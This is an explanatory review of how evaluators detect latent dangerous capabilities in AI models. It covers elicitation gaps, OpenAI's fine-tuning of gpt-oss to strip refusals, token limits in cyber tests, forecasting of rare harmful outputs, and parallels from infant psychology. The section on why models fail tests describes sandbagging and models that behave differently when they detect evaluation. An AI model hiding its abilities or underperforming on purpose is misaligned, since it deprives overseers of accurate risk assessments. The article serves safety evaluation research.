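# Detecting latent dangerous capabilities before they appear in prompted behaviour

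## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not show?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, or cause it itself, for example in a cyberattack or in biology. Developers run these tests before they release a model, mostly by giving it written instructions (prompts) and scoring its answers. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but did not show it under the prompts the evaluators tried. An ability that the model has but did not show is called a latent capability. To look for latent capabilities, researchers also train the model further, or alter or read its internal computations. Psychologists have long worked on a similar problem with infants, who cannot answer questions.

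OpenAI met this problem in 2025 while preparing gpt-oss, a language model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and train further. The model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI then trained a copy of the model, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests and for solving biology problems with a web browser. The copy scored higher than human experts on that test. It still scored below experts on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training material for that weakness.

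The original score of zero could not support a decision about release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the retrained copy and concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI released the model. Wallace and colleagues attribute the copy's improvement partly to the end of the refusals and partly to new biological skill gained in training, so the copy's score does not show exactly how much ability the original model already had.

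### Showing an ability and having it

Capability here means what a system can reliably do under some reasonable conditions, whether or not it does it on request. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, likewise treats dangerous capability as a potential, since actual harm also depends on the user's intent, where the model runs and any filter between the model and the user. Capability also differs from propensity, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The word "latent" can cause confusion because it has two senses. In the psychometric tradition that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows, every capability is latent because testers infer it from patterns of success rather than observing it directly. In the narrower sense that matters for safety, a capability is latent only while the model does not show it.

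"Reliably" needs a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two bounds on the probability that a model solves a given task. Below a tiny value ε, success is practically impossible; above a value δ, the model solves the task dependably; in between, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Where δ should lie depends on the ability. One correct answer in fifty attempts is poor performance for a calculator, but it may be enough for an attacker who can easily check each attempt. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore mostly want to measure best-case performance, meaning what a model can accomplish with enough resources to get around incidental failures. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates this from average performance.

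Elicitation is any procedure for making a model show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under ordinary prompting and its score under the best elicitation available. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that anyone who reports a capability without the elicitation method has described only a test set-up.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer a working distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French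 to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

On this definition, a capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know a prompt that brings it out, even if an attacker knows one. The definition also makes it very hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that nobody has tried might still work.

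Philosophers have proposed a stricter account, the conditional analysis of model abilities. It adapts an old idea that a person can do something if she would succeed on trying. On this account, a model is able to do φ if, under some background conditions (a choice of prompt, a way of sampling words from the model's probabilities), it reliably succeeds whenever an aim of doing φ best explains its output. "Trying" here implies no will or intention, and evaluators can test for it by changing the prompt. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question will get the original sum right but fail this test, so its success does not count. The dictionary prompt arguably fails in the same way, because looking words up explains the output better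 than knowing French does.

The two accounts treat refusals differently. For Greenblatt and colleagues, gpt-oss as released did not exhibit the biological ability, and whether it possessed the ability depends on whether some reasonable prompt would have got past the refusals. The conditional analysis discards refusals because they are not attempts, so a score of zero made up entirely of refusals is not evidence for or against the ability. This seems right, but discarding refusals leaves fewer attempts, which weakens any conclusion drawn from them. If safety training worked so well that a model never attempted the task under any prompt, the analysis might also imply that the model has an ability nobody could ever draw out.

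Both accounts have difficulty with further training. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition excludes abilities that only further training would reveal, although anyone with the weights could exploit them. Under the conditional analysis, the retrained model is a different model, so its success is indirect evidence about the original. The less training it took, the stronger that evidence is.

### Competence and performance

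In linguistics, Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) made a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Most readers struggle to follow a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", even though it breaks no rule of English. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limited memory. A reader with pencil and paper can work out what the sentence means.

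Chomsky also distrusted talk of "procedures of elicitation". He argued that any test of what speakers know must first give the right answer in clear cases, where the speakers' own intuitions settle the answer. We have no such intuitions from models to check a test against. Greenblatt and colleagues created clear cases by building password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

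*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, and its examples of missing knowledge are as useful as its examples of hidden knowledge. A monolingual English speaker who fails to understand a Mandarin sentence lacks the knowledge. The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is a harder case. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers taught Nim American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Signing had removed the most obvious alternative explanation for the failure, so Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

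Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give the example of an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas putting the same sums in a story changes the task demands. They compared asking a language model which word is likely to come next with reading off the probability it gives to the right word. A model can fail the first test because it mishandles the question. Across several kinds of task, the more demanding format lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters and less training, so it underestimates the abilities of weaker models more than those of stronger ones.

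### Why a model may fail a test of something it can do

The most common reason a model doesn't show an ability it has is a bad prompt or test setup. The question may be unclear, the answer format may be awkward, or the model may have no room to reason before answering. An agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, may get stuck on a login page unrelated to the skill being tested. Nothing in the model suppresses the ability in these cases, and a better test would reveal it.

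A model may also withhold what it can do. An evaluator who reads the answers will notice a refusal, but sandbagging is harder to spot because the poor answers look like honest failures. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberate underperformance, including hiding a capability to avoid restrictions on deployment. A developer could also train a model to score badly, with the same effect on the results. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, which makes sandbagging a less remote possibility.

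An ability can also form during training before any ordinary prompt can elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination absent from the training pictures. Early in training, the models produced images close to one of the kinds they had seen. Later, the researchers could get small blue circles by intervening on the model's internal representations, but the ordinary input still failed. The ordinary input worked only after more training.

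Park and colleagues used toy models and toy pictures, and they only hypothesise that their finding extends to generative models in general, so this reason has less support than the other two. The case is also hard to classify. If no prompt yet produces the small blue circle, the model lacks the ability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. Under the broader definition, it may have the ability, provided that the internal intervention counts as a reasonable condition and did not supply the answer.

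When a model truly lacks an ability, better prompts do not help, the model has nothing to withhold, and no internal change will produce the ability unless it amounts to teaching. Yet the score alone can look the same whether the model lacks the ability, is sandbagging, misread the question or has a skill that prompts do not yet reach. Different interventions would raise the score in each case, so an evaluator has to try them to tell the cases apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists methods for inferring rare or suppressed capabilities among the open research problems.

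### Methods that go beneath the answers

As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. The network produces these whether or not its final answer is good, so researchers hope to find information in them that the answer leaves out.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples, and it changes the weights. It can be used to test whether a model has an ability it does not show. If a model consistently fails at a task, but consistently solves new problems after fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions, those few examples can hardly have taught it the whole skill.

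Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In a common version, researchers find a direction v associated with a trait, such as compliance, and replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model then performs a task it did not perform without steering, it may already have had the ability.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as whether a passage of code contains a flaw. It does not change the model. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present, but it does not show that the model can act on it.

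Fine-tuning, steering and probing can each supply the ability they are meant to detect. Fine-tuning examples can teach the model the ability, a steering direction can carry part of the answer, and a probe can learn to work out something the model never did. Steering and probing also require access to the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, from least to most open, and note that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time.

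### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can miss an ability that a model has. The developer may then release the model with too few safeguards, and if the weights are open, nobody can recall the copies. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that underestimating a model's abilities in this way could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions.

An evaluator can also credit a model with an ability it lacks. A developer may then hold back a useful model, or divert effort from a real danger to an imaginary one. Suspicion alone is a poor reason to do either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilisational catastrophe, grants that evaluations leave gaps, but treats the gaps as grounds for uncertainty, not as proof that a model has a dangerous ability.

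Using more training examples or pushing harder on the activations tends to make an evaluator less likely to miss an ability the model has, but more likely to add one it lacks. How much this matters depends on whether users will have the model's weights. OpenAI could accept not knowing which had happened in gpt-oss, because an attacker with the weights could run similar training, and the harm would be the same whether that training uncovered the skill or taught it. The same result would be much harder to interpret for a model whose users can only send prompts, because they couldn't reach a skill that the evaluators taught but might need only one clever prompt to elicit a skill the model already had.

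## How much do prompted evaluations miss?

To produce text, a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared those probabilities with a model's answers to questions to test its knowledge of English. Hu and Frank later made the same kind of comparison.

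One of their examples begins "The keys to the cabinet". The verb must agree with "keys", so a model that has learnt agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The direct test gives the model only those five words and compares the two probabilities. The prompted test puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers. A model that handled the question perfectly would produce the same numbers both times. Suppose that "are" gets 0.3 and "is" gets 0.1 in the direct test, and the prompted test reverses those numbers. The model has learnt which verb belongs in the sentence, but an evaluator who used only the prompted test would conclude that it hadn't.

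Hu and Levy ran four experiments of this kind on six models, covering word prediction, grammar and plausibility (for example, that an archer is more likely to release an arrow than an interview). With a few exceptions, models scored higher when their probabilities were read directly than when they were prompted. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a prompted test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

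The linguist Roni Katzir had argued the opposite, that a model's failures are failures of competence. He reasoned that a person who slips on a hard sentence may recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities from the same text however long it has. Hu and Levy replied that the natural place to look for a model's competence is the probabilities it gives to sentences, and that its replies to questions are performance. They also pointed out that models can correct some errors when given time to write out their reasoning before answering.

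### Demands that weigh most on weaker models

When a test makes extra demands on memory or attention, young children's scores drop more than older children's. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern in language models, with more demanding tests lowering weaker models' scores more than stronger models'. They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been further trained as chat assistants. For each of four abilities, they paired a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

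One pair of tests used number puzzles. The first row of a puzzle reads 5 9 3, 8 9 2, 1 9 7; the second reads 8 4 7, 1 4 3, 5 4 2; the third reads 1 2 2, 5 2 7 and then a blank. The middle digit stays the same along each row, and each row uses 5, 8 and 1 as first digits and 3, 2 and 7 as last digits, so the missing entry is 8 2 3. In the production test, the model has to write those digits. In the forced-choice test, the researchers check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other answer on a fixed list. Suppose a model gives 8 2 3 a probability of 0.2, the best wrong answer on the list 0.1, and some string that is not on the list 0.3. With these same probabilities, the model passes the forced-choice test but fails the production test if it writes its most probable answer.

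Hu and Frank mostly measured the gap between tests in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy. On this scale, a fall from 95% to 80% is 1.56 and a fall from 80% to 50% is 1.39, so a gap does not appear to close just because both scores approach 100%. For word prediction, they compared log probabilities directly. The last column below shows whether the effect of the test method changes with model size (the interaction between the two).

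| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Interaction with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the answer | Choose from a list | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and a tempting one | Not significant |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |
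| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 |

In the three significant cases, the gap was smaller in larger models. The gap also narrowed with training. Hu and Frank gave the analogy and word-prediction tests to ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B (copies saved at different stages of training). The less demanding tests showed each ability earlier, so an evaluator who ran only the demanding ones would have concluded that it emerged later than it did. The interaction between training stage and test demand was significant for both abilities (z = 2.64, p = 0.008 for analogies; t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 for word prediction).

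The pattern did not hold everywhere. In the Pythia family, the gap between production and forced choice stayed about the same at every size. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as most of the others. In the grammar test, Pythia and OLMo models of all sizes scored close to chance when asked, which left little room for a trend.

Reflective reasoning is an exception. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. On problems like this, larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Small models slightly preferred the correct one, so the forced-choice test counted them as successful, but they gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither. The test left out those odd answers,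 so the small models' success is weak evidence of careful reasoning. A less demanding test can therefore overstate an ability as well as uncover one.

### Measured gaps in biology and cyber tests

In dangerous domains, evaluators have to compare a model's scores under weaker and stronger elicitation, because they can't infer the ability to carry out a cyberattack, for example, from next-word probabilities.

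The clearest gap in biology comes from gpt-oss. On a test of long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy retrained by Wallace and colleagues passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%, partly because the retraining added new skill. The researchers also tried using more computation, by having many copies of the model answer multiple-choice biology questions and taking the most popular answer, but this did not improve the score.

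The same team found almost no gap in cybersecurity. They used capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. The original gpt-oss never refused these, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on easier exercises raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. Training on a stronger model's solutions added at most four percentage points, as did having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero without hints, including OpenAI's stronger o3. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early. The methods they tried did not fix these habits, though a better prompt might have fixed some of them.

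Other evaluators have found larger gaps in cyber tests, especially with newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, including by giving it better instructions and a better command-line tool. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that performance rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) that a basic scaffold needed.

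Token limits mattered more. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task, mainly to control costs. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with much higher caps, which AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the higher cap cost about $10 on average, so an attacker could easily afford more tokens than many evaluators had allowed.

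AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gap as a time horizon, here the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the estimated cyber horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result from another group, Lyptus Research. At a 50% success rate, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

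The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it appears to extend a fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. In May 2026, AISI gave the longest task in this cyber suite as 12 hours. A separate AISI exercise, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, offers more direct evidence. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million cap, every model that completed it would have run out of tokens and failed.

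### What repeated attempts reveal

A single attempt can also miss something a model does only occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001, that chance is less than 10% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000.

After release, a model may answer billions of requests, when evaluators have tried only a few thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to use the smaller set of requests to predict rare behaviour in the larger one. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. A request that has so far met only refusals may still have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. Researchers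 can estimate it by sampling many answers, or compute the probability of one particular harmful answer directly.

Most requests have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones, so much of the risk comes from the extremes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores log S(ψ) is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n for a much larger n then gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, the score that only one request in n exceeds.

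They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence.

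The method assumes that later requests will resemble the test requests, which fails if an attacker learns from each refusal and changes tactics. It also fits a line to only ten data points. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer or a keyword, as an easily measured proxy for useful instructions.

Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts mainly concern whether a model will release information it has been trained to withhold. For a skilled task, how useful a rare success is depends on the consequences of the failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag set at least once. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, where failures go unnoticed, but that hundreds of failures would deter someone trying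 to stay hidden on a live system.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Judging from Hu and Frank's results, today's models probably show only small gaps from misread questions and awkward answer formats, because they are much larger and better trained. This is hard to check on leading models because Hu and Frank's comparison requires access to word probabilities. OpenAI, for example, withdrew access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its models. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about scaffolds and token limits, and the findings on the two support different conclusions.

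Scaffolds seem to matter less than they did, at least in software work. According to *Frontier Lag*, the evaluation organisation METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation changed results on some agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. AISI compared the best available scaffolds with a simple one on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. The best scaffolds' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since begun to shrink. AISI could not tell whether this was because models now need less help or because few of the test's problems were still hard for them.

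METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the first explanation. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code, and GPT-5 no better in Codex, than with METR's default scaffolds, one of which just lets the model act, see the result and act again. However, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds across several benchmarks and found tentative signs that specialist scaffolds can outperform one general-purpose scaffold.

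Token limits have become more important as models have improved. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 performed on seven benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. On the cyber exercises, the performance of all ten models tested was still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently.

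AISI's time-horizon figures show the same trend, although less strongly than it first appears. One recent model's time horizon increased from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That is a sixfold gain, compared with sevenfold for the strongest models. But across models released over the past year, the fitted rate of progress was about 60% higher with the larger cap. An evaluator who kept to the old cap would have underestimated both the models' abilities and how quickly they were improving.

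This does not contradict Hu and Frank, because a confusing question and a token limit affect models differently. A stronger model loses less from a confusing question because it is better at understanding it, but loses more from a token limit because it is better at making progress over a long task. A weak model that is already stuck loses nothing from the limit. On The Last Ones, for example, the oldest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving well before its cap, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest that it had reached the limit of its ability.

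The measured gap also depends on what counts as an ordinary test. AISI reports that performance on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the cap went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues instead started from the caps that evaluators typically use on those benchmarks, about 7 million and 16 million tokens, and found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. Exceeding the usual caps added nearly 12 points on both FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge), but 0.3 points on HealthBench (medical reasoning). The FrontierMath average is based on 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

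Prompted evaluations of current models can miss a lot in cybersecurity when the cap is low, and nearly everything when the model refuses, but a competent evaluator who uses a generous cap on a software task probably misses much less. In some cyber tests, the gap is now hard to measure. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite, even with the 2.5-million cap. A larger budget could barely raise those scores, and the tasks are too short to show what the models could do with one.

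### Scores that are too high

Stronger elicitation can make a model look more capable than it would be in use. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic for cyber tasks, because an attacker often finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but someone asking for help with a laboratory procedure gets no such feedback before carrying it out. The researchers also gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it later abandoned that answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

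Contaminated test data can raise a score without any special elicitation. If a benchmark's questions and answers appeared in a model's training text, the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Hu and Levy guarded against this by building some of their test items from news articles published in March 2023, almost certainly after their models' training data ended. Hu and Frank used public test sets that some models may have seen, and argued that this mattered little because they were comparing two ways of testing the same material. That is a reasonable defence of the gap they measured, but it would not justify treating either score as an accurate measure of ability.

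A model with a web browser can look up the answers during a test. Before testing gpt-oss on capture-the-flag exercises, Wallace and colleagues used another model to list websites that carried solutions, and blocked them all. They also blocked any page that contained the hidden text the model had to find or, in most cases, the exercise's name. They saw no cheating after that. Without these precautions, the model could have scored higher by finding solutions online, which would have looked like an improvement in hacking ability.

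Automatic marking can overstate ability too. In METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% (±19 points) of a set of software tasks. METR then checked whether the project could have used the code as it stood, looking for inadequate tests, missing documentation and poor maintainability, and concluded that the automatic score had overestimated the model's ability. Cyber tests may have a similar weakness, because many pose a single staged problem. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that evaluators were still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

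## How do psychologists find knowledge that a child cannot yet express?

Psychologists have to infer what young infants know from things the infants already do, such as looking. Older children can answer questions, but a wrong answer may come from a confusing question or from an idea the child has only begun to form. Psychologists have several ways to look for knowledge that a wrong answer doesn't reveal. Some closely resemble the methods researchers now use on language models, and have been criticised for much longer.

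### Looking instead of reaching

Object permanence is the understanding that an object still exists when it is hidden. The psychologist Jean Piaget tested for it by covering an attractive toy with a cloth. Infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that, for these infants, a hidden object no longer existed.

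Searching takes more than that knowledge, though, because the infant has to move the cloth to reach the toy. Infants begin to combine two actions like this at about nine months, which is also when they begin to search. An infant who knew where the toy was could still fail Piaget's test. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried tests that needed no such planning. He found, for example, that five-month-olds would reach for an object after he darkened the room. Critics replied that the infants might only be continuing a movement they had begun while the lights were on.

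Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) wanted a test whose results this explanation could not account for, so in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* they measured how long infants looked. They tested 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a wooden screen that started flat. It swung up and over like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees, until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. They repeated this movement until the infant's looking time had fallen by at least half, which took an average of about seven trials.

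They then put a yellow box behind the screen. The infant could see the box at first, but the screen hid it as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen went through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box intact. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch the infant's view to an identical screen with no box in its way.)

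The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004), as they should if they remembered the box and expected it to stop the screen. They had already watched the 180-degree movement in that event many times. If they had paid attention only to the screen, they should have looked longer at the shorter movement, which was new to them.

Infants might also find a 180-degree swing more interesting than a 120-degree one. To check, Baillargeon and colleagues showed both movements to 22 other infants with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants had no overall preference (p = 0.42), although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. Parents wore glasses that blocked their view, and the observers who recorded the infants' looking could not see the events.

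Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used a similar method with younger infants. Four-and-a-half-month-olds showed the preference, as did the three-and-a-half-month-olds who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen. Psychologists call the method violation of expectation. According to Baillargeon, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological and Sociomoral Reasoning in Infancy*, the method is appealing because it helps separate limits on what infants understand from limits on what they can do, either of which could explain why an infant fails to search.

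Hu and Levy read a model's word probabilities directly, instead of questioning it, for much the same reason. But looking time is harder to interpret than a probability, because infants look longer at things for many reasons. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) defend the method but accept that researchers must check every positive result against simpler explanations. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) favour a simpler explanation of the rotating-screen results, a mixture of preferences for novel and familiar events.

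### Understanding words before speaking

Most children say their first words around their first birthday, and psychologists long thought that children began to understand words only a few months before that. *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) tested 33 infants aged six to nine months. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen showing two pictures, one of a food and one of a body part, such as a banana and some hair. A visor kept the parent from seeing the screen. The parent heard a sentence over headphones, such as "Look at the banana", and repeated it aloud. An eye tracker then recorded where the infant looked over the next few seconds.

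An infant might look at the banana simply because bananas are more interesting than hair. Bergelson and Swingley therefore scored each pair of pictures, A and B, as

score = (share of looking at A when the parent names A) − (share of looking at A when the parent names B).

Suppose an infant spends 60% of the time looking at the banana after hearing "banana" and 50% after hearing "hair". The difference, 0.10, is the infant's score. An infant who looks at the banana 60% of the time whatever the parent says scores zero. The average score was 0.074, and 26 of the 33 infants scored above zero (p = 0.001). The six- and seven-month-olds also scored above chance when the researchers analysed them separately.

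In a harder version, the infants saw one scene with several related things, such as a table with a banana, a spoon, milk and juice. After hearing a word, 22 of the 33 looked more at the thing it named. This evidence is weaker, because the effect was significant when the researchers averaged over infants (p = 0.020) but not quite significant when they averaged over words (p = 0.058).

The infants' parents had not noticed this knowledge. When asked which of 395 common words their child understood, they most often answered none. Parents see their children for many hours a day, so people can evidently miss an ability even in someone whose ordinary behaviour they know well. The experiment also has an advantage over any method that has to teach in order to test. It involved no training, so the infants must have learnt the words at home.

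However, the effect is small and was shown only for the group as a whole. Each infant heard each word on only three trials, too few to establish which words a particular infant knew. Bergelson and Swingley also note that an infant's idea of a banana may differ from an adult's, perhaps depending more on how bananas look than on what people do with them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular model has a particular ability could not rely on a group average, but can test the same model thousands of times, which would be impractical with an infant.

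Later results are mixed. *Early word comprehension in infants* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2015) repeated the finding in 49 infants aged six to 16 months, with new words, and with video clips instead of pictures. But *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* reports that infants showed such knowledge only with additional cues from frequency. If infants can match a common word to a common object because both are common, some of their success may not require knowing the word's meaning.

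### Gestures that differ from speech

When an adult pours water from a tall glass into a wide dish, many five-year-olds think that the amount of water has changed. Piaget called the understanding that the amount stays the same "conservation". In 1986, Church and Goldin-Meadow gave several conservation tasks to children aged five to eight and asked them to explain their answers. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) describes how many children gestured as they spoke, and how some of their gestures did not match their words. One girl said that the dish was lower than the glass while curving her hand into a wide C near the dish and a narrower C near the glass. She mentioned only height, but her gestures showed that she had also noticed width.

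The researchers classified 46% of the children in that study as often producing such mismatches. These children gained more from the lesson on conservation than the others did. The researchers counted a child as improved only if, after the lesson, the child gave a correct reason that he or she had not given before.

The same group found this pattern again in a study of arithmetic, *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992). The study included 37 children aged nine and ten, none of whom at first solved any problems of the form 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. One child said that he had added 5, 3 and 4, but pointed to all four numbers and then to the blank. The mismatch showed that he had more than one method in mind, although both the spoken and the gestured methods were wrong.

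The researchers then taught the children the principle that both sides of an equation must have the same total, and gave them a new test that used multiplication. Of the 13 children with mismatches in at least half of their explanations, 62% passed, compared with 25% of the other 24 (p = 0.03).

The arithmetic study is the strongest case in this literature of a hidden sign predicting a later ability, because it withstands an objection that undid several earlier cases. Researchers had often reported that children with partial knowledge of conservation were especially ready to learn, because they scored higher than other children after training. In 1977 the psychologist Charles Brainerd reanalysed many of these studies and found that the children with partial knowledge had also scored higher before training and had not gained more from it. He added that researchers should not use the same measure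 to identify which children are ready to learn and to judge how much they learn. In the arithmetic study, every child started from zero, and the researchers used gestures to make the prediction and test scores to check it.

The study is small, and its result depends on counting explanations that children gave without gestures. When Perry and colleagues left those out, the figures became 53% and 38%, and the difference was no longer significant. They argue that these explanations belong in the count because each expresses a single idea. That is reasonable, but they made the argument after Stone, Webb and Mahootian had left such explanations out and found that mismatches did not predict learning in 15-year-olds. The kind of teaching mattered too. When children learnt only a procedure for solving the addition problems, those with many mismatches did no better than the rest.

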